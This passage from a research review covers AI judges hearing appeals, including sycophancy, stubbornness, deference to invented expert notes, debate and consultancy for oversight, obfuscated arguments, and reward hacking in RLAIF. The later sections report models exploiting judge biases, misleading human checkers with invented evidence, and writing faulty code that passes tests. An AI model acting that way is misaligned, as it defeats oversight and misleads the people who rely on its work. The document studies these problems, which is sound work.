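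| Version | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Balanced training worked much better on safety than on knowledge, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. Whether it beats resist-only training on safety depends on how many of the challenged answers were right. Both trained versions answered about 90% of the safety questions correctly at first. If someone challenged every answer, the balanced version would end at about 84% and the resist-only version would stay near 90%. If only half the challenged answers were right, the balanced version would end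 with 78% of them right and the resist-only version with 50%. At these rates, the balanced version is the better choice when fewer than about 84% of the challenged answers were right, so an operator needs to know roughly what that share is to choose between them.

In both of these training studies, the challenger named the right answer whenever the model was wrong, so a model could earn credit just by agreeing. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure and evidence separately in four small open models. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer without support. When the model was wrong, it received a reference note that supported the right answer, such as an encyclopedia passage or a worked solution.

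Training against pressure often made the models worse at using the notes. On a fact-checking task, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note also fell, by 54 points. Training the models both to resist pressure and to use the notes helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset it didn't improve both. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviours, which may be why they are hard to train separately.

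When the same notes began with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note", the average share of wrong answers corrected fell by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. This suggests giving the judge a student's textbook page as a document, separate from the student's opinion of it. But every note in the comparison supported the right answer, so the change might help a false note just as much.

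### Stubbornness in newer models

Some recent models resist users well but may have become harder to correct. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They added a suggested answer to each question and attributed it to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was correct if the model had answered incorrectly, and incorrect otherwise.

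Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27%, while Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. By the usual measure, Opus 5 is far less sycophantic, but both models followed the source only about 1.3 times as often as the user. Opus 5 was less responsive to both, and hardly better at telling a strong source from a weak one. These figures combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many of Opus 5's refusals were mistakes. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made the models less likely to follow the source as well as the user.

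A judge can also look stubborn because it has too little space to reason before it answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models whether they were sure of their answers, and varied how much they could write before settling on a final one. With a limit of 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by about one point. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by almost six points.

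Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide self-correction. But the first answer in these tests was a single letter with no reasoning, so the challenge also gave the model its first chance to reason. A neutral request to think again might have helped just as much. Either way, an operator should let the judge finish its reasoning before it rules on an appeal. Even with the higher limit, Qwen3-4B gave up 39% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short, compared with 12% when it finished.

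### Verdicts that rest on prior beliefs

A judge may also reject a good argument because it disagrees with the conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on different sides of subjective, harmful and false claims. Models scored bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs above well-made arguments against those beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures, the model inflated a rating because it agreed with the claim. The same bias appeared when models marked essays and judged debates.

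A judge deciding whether a claim is true should give some weight to what it already knows, especially when the argument supports a known falsehood. Bias toward prior beliefs does the most harm when the judge's knowledge is out of date. If a student cited a recent result that overturned what the judge learned in training, the argument would have to overcome the old belief, and the judge might report the conflict as a weakness in the argument.

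In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model defends an answer more firmly when it has seen the evidence. They used 60 questions from Italy's state exam for doctors, each with a medical image such as a heart trace or an X-ray. A leading commercial model answered each question twice, once with the real image and once with a blank white rectangle, and the researchers then challenged its answers.

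When told that three specialists agreed on another answer, the model changed 94% of its answers with the real image and 98% with the blank one, a gap of two questions. When only asked whether it was sure, it changed 63% with the real image and 52% with the blank one. A second model, tested on 38 questions with the claim about specialists, changed 34% with the real image and 37% with the blank one. None of these comparisons gave good evidence that having the image made a model less likely to change its answer.

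In one case, the model first said that the image was blank and that it couldn't read a heart trace. When asked whether it was sure, it replied that it could now see a trace and described an irregular rhythm. Two turns later it said again that the image was blank, but still picked another answer.

The study is weakened by the fact that the model had previously answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly with or without the image, so it may not have used the image even when it had one. It answered just four questions correctly with the image but not without it. It abandoned all four right answers at the first challenge, but four is too few to support a firm conclusion. The high share of corrupting flips, 99 of 100, was to be expected because those flips came from the 38 questions, where the model had almost no wrong answers to correct. Still, an operator can't assume that a judge has checked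 the evidence just because it stands by its verdict.

### Checking claims with tools

Giving the judge tools ought to help, since it can look up a citation or run a program instead of guessing, but the judge has to do the checking itself. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user merely reported what a lookup tool had returned, most models followed the claim nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves.

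Running the check doesn't guarantee that the judge will act on the result. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. After recording each judge's verdict, they had it judge the same work again with a note stating that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

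In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the "expert" and failed the agent. A panel of three AI models attributed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's to this kind of failure, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. Opus 4.7 was also on the panel, so it helped classify its own failures. Both Claude models flipped more often when they had investigated for longer. The smaller open models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

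The note did the most damage when it appeared in the operator's instructions or in a final message to the judge. It had roughly half the effect when the researchers inserted it into the record of the agent's own work, where an agent being judged could most easily put it.

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. The second required the judge to list the task's requirements and cite an observed result for each. The third was a set of rules for checking claims, drawn from the judge's past runs. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific observed failure. The last column, calculated from their rounded figures, gives the break-even share of challenged verdicts that were right. Hearing such notes raises accuracy only if the actual share is lower.

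| Safeguard | Right verdicts given up | Wrong verdicts corrected | Break-even share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 63% |
| Instruction not to defer | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 54% |
| Rules from past runs | 8% | 13% | 62% |
| Second pass over "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 64% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the safeguards removed more helpful flips than harmful ones. For the instruction not to defer, this is true in percentage points, but the instruction removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%), so the flips that remained were more likely to be corrections. Even with the instruction, a judge that is right 80% of the time would lose accuracy if everyone challenged it. The researchers also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note it had to resist, so it may do worse against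 an unfamiliar tactic.

Many of the lost corrections also had little value. Only about a third of the helpful flips in the study came from better investigation, such as a check the judge had skipped the first time. In most of the others, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right.

### Naming the error before changing a verdict

In Dutta and Moharir's experiments, judges that reversed their verdicts wrote new justifications for the reversals. Dutta and Moharir propose requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before it changes its verdict, but they did not test this rule. Related tests suggest that it would help little unless someone also checks the error the judge names.

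In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in some bridges. The student insisted that the solution was wrong because friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. Each model had to say whether the work was correct and, if not, give the number of the first wrong step.

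The models still rejected some correct work when they had to say which step was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected half. When a solution did contain a mistake and the student asked neutrally whether the solution was correct, every model flagged it and named the step with the mistake at least 90% of the time.

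Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask the neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections might have happened without any pressure. The student's message also asked for a mistake, which made "there isn't one" an awkward answer. In a real appeal, the rule would usually apply to an error in the judge's own reasoning, which may be harder to invent than an error in a student's proof.

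The other results are also discouraging. In Brown and colleagues' study, a second pass that looked for a specific failure barely reduced the harmful flips, though it covered only "fail" verdicts. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect. But Lee tried this only with the 96-token limit, which left the model little room to find a reason.

A stricter version, which none of these experiments tested, would check the named error separately. If a judge restores the mark for the proof because "line 3 covers both cases", another model or a person could read line 3 and check whether it does.

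### A fresh judge that has not seen the plea

An operator could also remove the pressure by sending the disputed point to a fresh copy of the model, without the student's plea. Dutta and Moharir list independent adjudication among the safeguards they did not test. Several experiments have tested parts of the idea, but none has tested all of it.

Starting a new session does not reliably keep a judge from abandoning a right answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, side-by-side comparison preserved more right answers than replies did, but Suttle and Lillis found that some judges gave way more often in a new session. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues found that 8.1% of the algebra responses changed from right to wrong when the rebuttal was presented outside the original conversation, compared with 3.5% inside it. In all these cases, the new session still contained the opposing argument.

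Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answer, and that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim still influenced the answer about as much as before. A fresh judge would therefore need to be kept from reading the plea, because telling it that the student won't see the verdict wouldn't be enough.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating pressure from evidence. Its method first asks the model to quote the parts of a message that apply pressure and the parts that give relevant information. It then changes the model's internal processing so that the pressure counts for less and the information for more. When a user's claim conflicted with a supplied passage, the method reduced how often one version of Qwen followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%, and raised how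 often it followed the passage from 44% to 58%. Picking the same number of words at random removed most of the benefit, so the improvement depended largely on which words were picked.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a judge from another company can't use it. The test also counted a response as correct if it followed the passage, even when the researchers had put a false answer there. It therefore shows that a model can separate a plea from a factual claim, but not that it can check the claim. For an appeal, one model could extract the student's point about line 3, and a fresh judge could check it against the proof. A trial of this arrangement would need valid objections as well as bad ones, because the first model might remove a valid one along with the plea.

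## Debate experiments, in which the judge also hears an opponent

When a student appeals against the mark for a proof, usually nobody defends the mark, so the judge has to find the weak points in the appeal by itself. An operator could instead have a second model oppose the appeal. Researchers call this debate, and have studied it mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

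Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game for two equally capable models:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

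The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both models do best by telling the truth, because the opponent can attack any lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the judge has to decide whether a photograph it can't see shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which neither can fake. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob insists that it is green there, Alice can reveal a pixel that shows it isn't, and win. The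 judge only has to look at one pixel, because each lie forces Bob into another that is easier to check.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

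Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one advocate, the same judge is limited to NP, the problems whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

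Their experiment was much simpler. The judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie during the game. An operator might likewise make a party state its objection in full before it sees the opponent's reply.

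### Consultancy and the early results

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears and may question a single advocate. An unopposed appeal is much like consultancy, since one interested party chooses what the judge hears. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in these consultancies than in debates, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

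Debate's best results came from early experiments in which the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Debate beat consultancy, and human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Gains were also smaller in later tests on mathematics, coding and logic.

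### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up on the idea. In the debate version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for an assigned statement and the judge asked questions. Judges chose a statement before and after the exchange.

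| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
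| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The study had 507 human judges across five experiments, but the 41.3% and 57.6% come from only one experiment. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The increase is statistically significant, but the group started well below chance, and random guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The debate and consultancy groups differed by about nine points at the end, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. The result is encouraging but weaker than the 16-point rise makes it look.

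Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before, but the difference could also be due to chance. More confident people were right more often. Among people who had judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Dutta and Moharir's AI judges, by contrast, reported high confidence even in verdicts they later reversed.

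Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss after a debate were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Its accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy than after debate.

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, which left little for a debate to improve, so the researchers also instructed judges to start with either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to reinforce Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief, while consultancy, in which it heard only one advocate, weakened that belief whether it was true or false. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false one. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92%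 to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. Its overall accuracy after debates rose from 50% to 60%, and from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. But judges were instructed both to answer from their assigned point of view and to abandon it if they heard strong enough reasons. They may have kept their initial answers partly because they were following the first instruction.

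### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined individual human verdicts into group votes. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with simple majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In groups that held one, 63.0% of people were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

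AI judges that discussed a case tended to conform to the majority. The table shows how often judges that were in the minority after a debate changed their answers during the discussion, on panels that didn't have to reach a consensus.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who corrected theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
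| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right reported slightly more confidence. On panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on these mixed panels also had made-up personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

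Forcing a panel of three identical judges to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because some panels in which most judges started with a true belief ended up agreeing on the wrong answer. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. An operator who uses a panel to hear appeals should probably collect separate votes without discussion, although Carro and colleagues did not test voting on mixed panels.

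### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate closer to an appeal. One model, the proposer, wrote and defended an answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and nothing was hidden from the judge. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer, which had chosen which answer to defend.

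The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
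|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain when debate helps. The larger Qwen pair's gain also halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

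Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In appeals, this would mean yielding to fewer bad objections without dismissing more good ones. Most experiments on resisting pressure did not find this improvement, because judges that abandoned fewer right verdicts also corrected fewer wrong ones.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings, so an operator could have a critic examine each appeal once and skip the longer exchange. Further turns may matter more when debate is used to train models, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra turns helped a weak judge more than a strong one.

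### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters who must defend fixed positions can't admit a mistake. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change sides. Two models that had given different answers looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement. For up to five turns, each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's, before a weaker judge decided.

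The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right. On average, the judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after this procedure, 57.0% after reading arguments the two models had written independently, and 49.2% after a debate, which is no better than guessing between the two answers.

The judge contributed very little to the new procedure. The models agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Over a third of those agreed answers were wrong. The better model in each pair had been right about 65% of the time before any discussion, so a judge that knew which model to trust could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion.

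The more accurate procedure also varied between pairs. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, accuracy was 67.6% after the collaborative procedure and 54.6% with independent arguments. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 56.5% after the collaborative procedure and 59.3% with independent arguments. Stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest, which makes the method a poor fit for most appeals. A student who wants a higher mark, for example, has no reason to concede. But two models that an operator asked to review the same appeal could use the method, if someone checked what they agreed on.

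### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Most debate experiments treat lying as defending a false statement, although a debater might sincerely believe that statement. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what the debaters believed. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, wording each question five different ways, and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently across wordings. The models then debated both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

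All four debaters won more often when arguing for the position they had favoured beforehand. This fits the claim that lying is harder, but the judge may also have tended to share the debaters' opinions. Across 24 verdicts on each question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time on average, whoever argued for it. If the debaters tended to favour those sides too, they would win more often with positions they believed even if they argued equally well for both. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether truth has an advantage.

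GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what their authors believed. It rated arguments that went against the author's belief as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments also cited more evidence. A judge therefore can't reliably tell whether a party believes its own appeal from how clear, relevant or well supported the appeal is.

When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view for one that suited a description of the judge. An operator should therefore tell parties as little as possible about the judge's opinions. The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could reply to the first's latest argument. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage.

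### Why the results differ

Whether debate helps depends largely on what the judge lacks. In the hidden-text experiments, the judge lacked evidence that a debater could supply. Carro and colleagues' AI judges usually knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a plausible falsehood could still mislead them. In the programming and puzzle experiments, the judge had all the evidence but couldn't always find the error, which a capable critic could point out.

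The gap in ability between judge and debaters probably matters too. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit from the debates, and that the smallest models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. People did benefit, though they were presumably at the greatest disadvantage. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The debaters' relative skill also matters, as Suttle and Lillis's legal cases showed.

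The experiments also differ in how they set up the consultant and choose questions. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time misleads the judge more often than one who chooses an answer and is usually right, so comparing debate with the first kind of consultant makes debate look better. Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which two strong models disagreed, which are probably harder than average.

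An appeal about line 3 of a proof most resembles the programming experiments, because the judge can see the whole proof. An opponent would help mainly by spotting errors the judge misses. A moderation appeal may depend on earlier messages or local slang that the judge hasn't seen, and an opponent who knows that context could help more.

### Arguments too long to refute

Even a capable opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In *Debate update*, they call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

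Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but the similar arguments they built about physics problems were much harder to tell from honest ones.

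The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant and would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong. Eventually it has enough false assumptions to support almost anything. If one step in a thousand is false and the opponent can only pick steps at random, it will find the false step once in a thousand tries. An honest debater's long, correct argument looks much the same to the judge, because nearly every step the judge checks is right in both cases.

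Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task to deal with this problem:

1. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.
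4. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the RSA example, Bob could express doubt about both halves, and Alice couldn't show he was wrong about either without factoring the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computing power as a dishonest Alice. An honest Alice can also win if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Three members of the group found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

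Alice can lose with a correct but delicate argument, because the procedure can't distinguish such arguments from false ones and rejects them. A student whose proof relies on many uncertain steps would have to find a more robust proof or lose the appeal.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is actually false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that she has misdescribed. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she cites, and has at least a one in four chance of catching her:

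(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she then loses. When an argument has several layers, the chances of catching a lie at each layer multiply. With three layers and a one in four chance at each, a single run catches a lie at least one time in 64. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time, while checking three full layers of 99 claims would take almost a million checks.

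In this procedure, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgement. But both procedures assume the judge answers the last, small question correctly. They would not help a judge like the one that confirmed that all 200 rows of data had arrived and then deferred to an invented expert.

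### When there is no opponent

An operator can appoint a critic even if nobody has an interest in opposing the appeal. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the critic should write one independent critique and be free to agree with the student. Before relying on the critic, the operator should use cases with known answers to test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

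Without a critic, the judge can choose its own checks. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which a party's argument never counts as evidence in itself. The judge accepts a claim only after the claim passes enough checks, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The judge picks some of the checks at random so that the party can't steer the judge away from the weak points.

The number of checks a judge needs depends on how likely each check is to expose an error. If each random check has a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim, as in the example of the published papers, 11 checks bring the risk of accepting one below 5%. If only one of 20 entries in a conference schedule is wrong, the judge would need 59 random checks to bring the risk below 5%, so it should read all 20 entries instead.

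Each extra check also gives a valid appeal another chance to fail. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of the checks on a true claim would reject about 10% of true claims over 11 checks, and at 5% it would reject 43%. The judge may also pass items it should have failed. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires a known limit on how often this happens, whatever the party says. A language model may have no such limit if it changes its verdict when someone cites three invented reviewers.

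## Training experiments, in which a model learns to win over its judge

A model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can become persuasive without anyone asking for it, because it gets many thousands of attempts to win over its judge. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training usually doesn't update the judge, so a phrase that gets undeserved marks once will keep getting them.

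### How a small bias becomes a habit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the judge consistently rewards for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length or flattery, and noise is random variation. In these terms, reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias while average true quality stays level or falls.

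Suppose a model writes two equally good proofs, one of which praises its own rigour, and the judge gives self-praise an extra 0.05. If the noise in each score is typically about 0.2, the noise will usually decide which proof scores higher. But over 1,000 such pairs, the noise in the average score difference shrinks to about 0.009, while the 0.05 remains. Averaging several scores for each answer doesn't help, because it reduces only the noise.

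Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one bias at a time. One AI judge scored answers against written criteria, and a second added 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid layout. The researchers treated the first judge's score as the true quality, although that judge presumably had biases of its own. They trained Qwen3-4B either to follow instructions or to give medical advice.

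The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The last column gives the model's score on a test of the skill it was practising. Training without a planted bias raised that score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medical advice.

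| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical advice | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

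Within each task, the model found the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces such a feature along with the good work, and that the bonus takes over once the feature is common enough. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers varied the size of the bonus. Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model worse at both tasks than before training. It also took the longest to appear, and an operator who tested the judge for 400 steps would have seen no sign of it.

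The researchers also built an AI agent to find when hacking began from the training logs, without access to the separate scores. It compared answers from early and late in training, and its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step on its own found no hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

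Training can also teach a model to win over human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models, now old, on rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten to check a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With one of the rewards, people accepted 65% of wrong answers about passages, up from 41% before training. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. They had also learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people ran. This is less surprising, because the programming reward was for passing the two easiest tests.

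### A frozen judge, with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three procedures:

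1. A solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
2. A critic reads the solution and attacks it before the judge decides.
3. The solver also gets to answer the critic before the judge decides.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts it won, and the critic's was the remaining share. One model learned both roles and could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see. The researchers used the known right answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded right answers directly and so gave a rough ceiling on performance.

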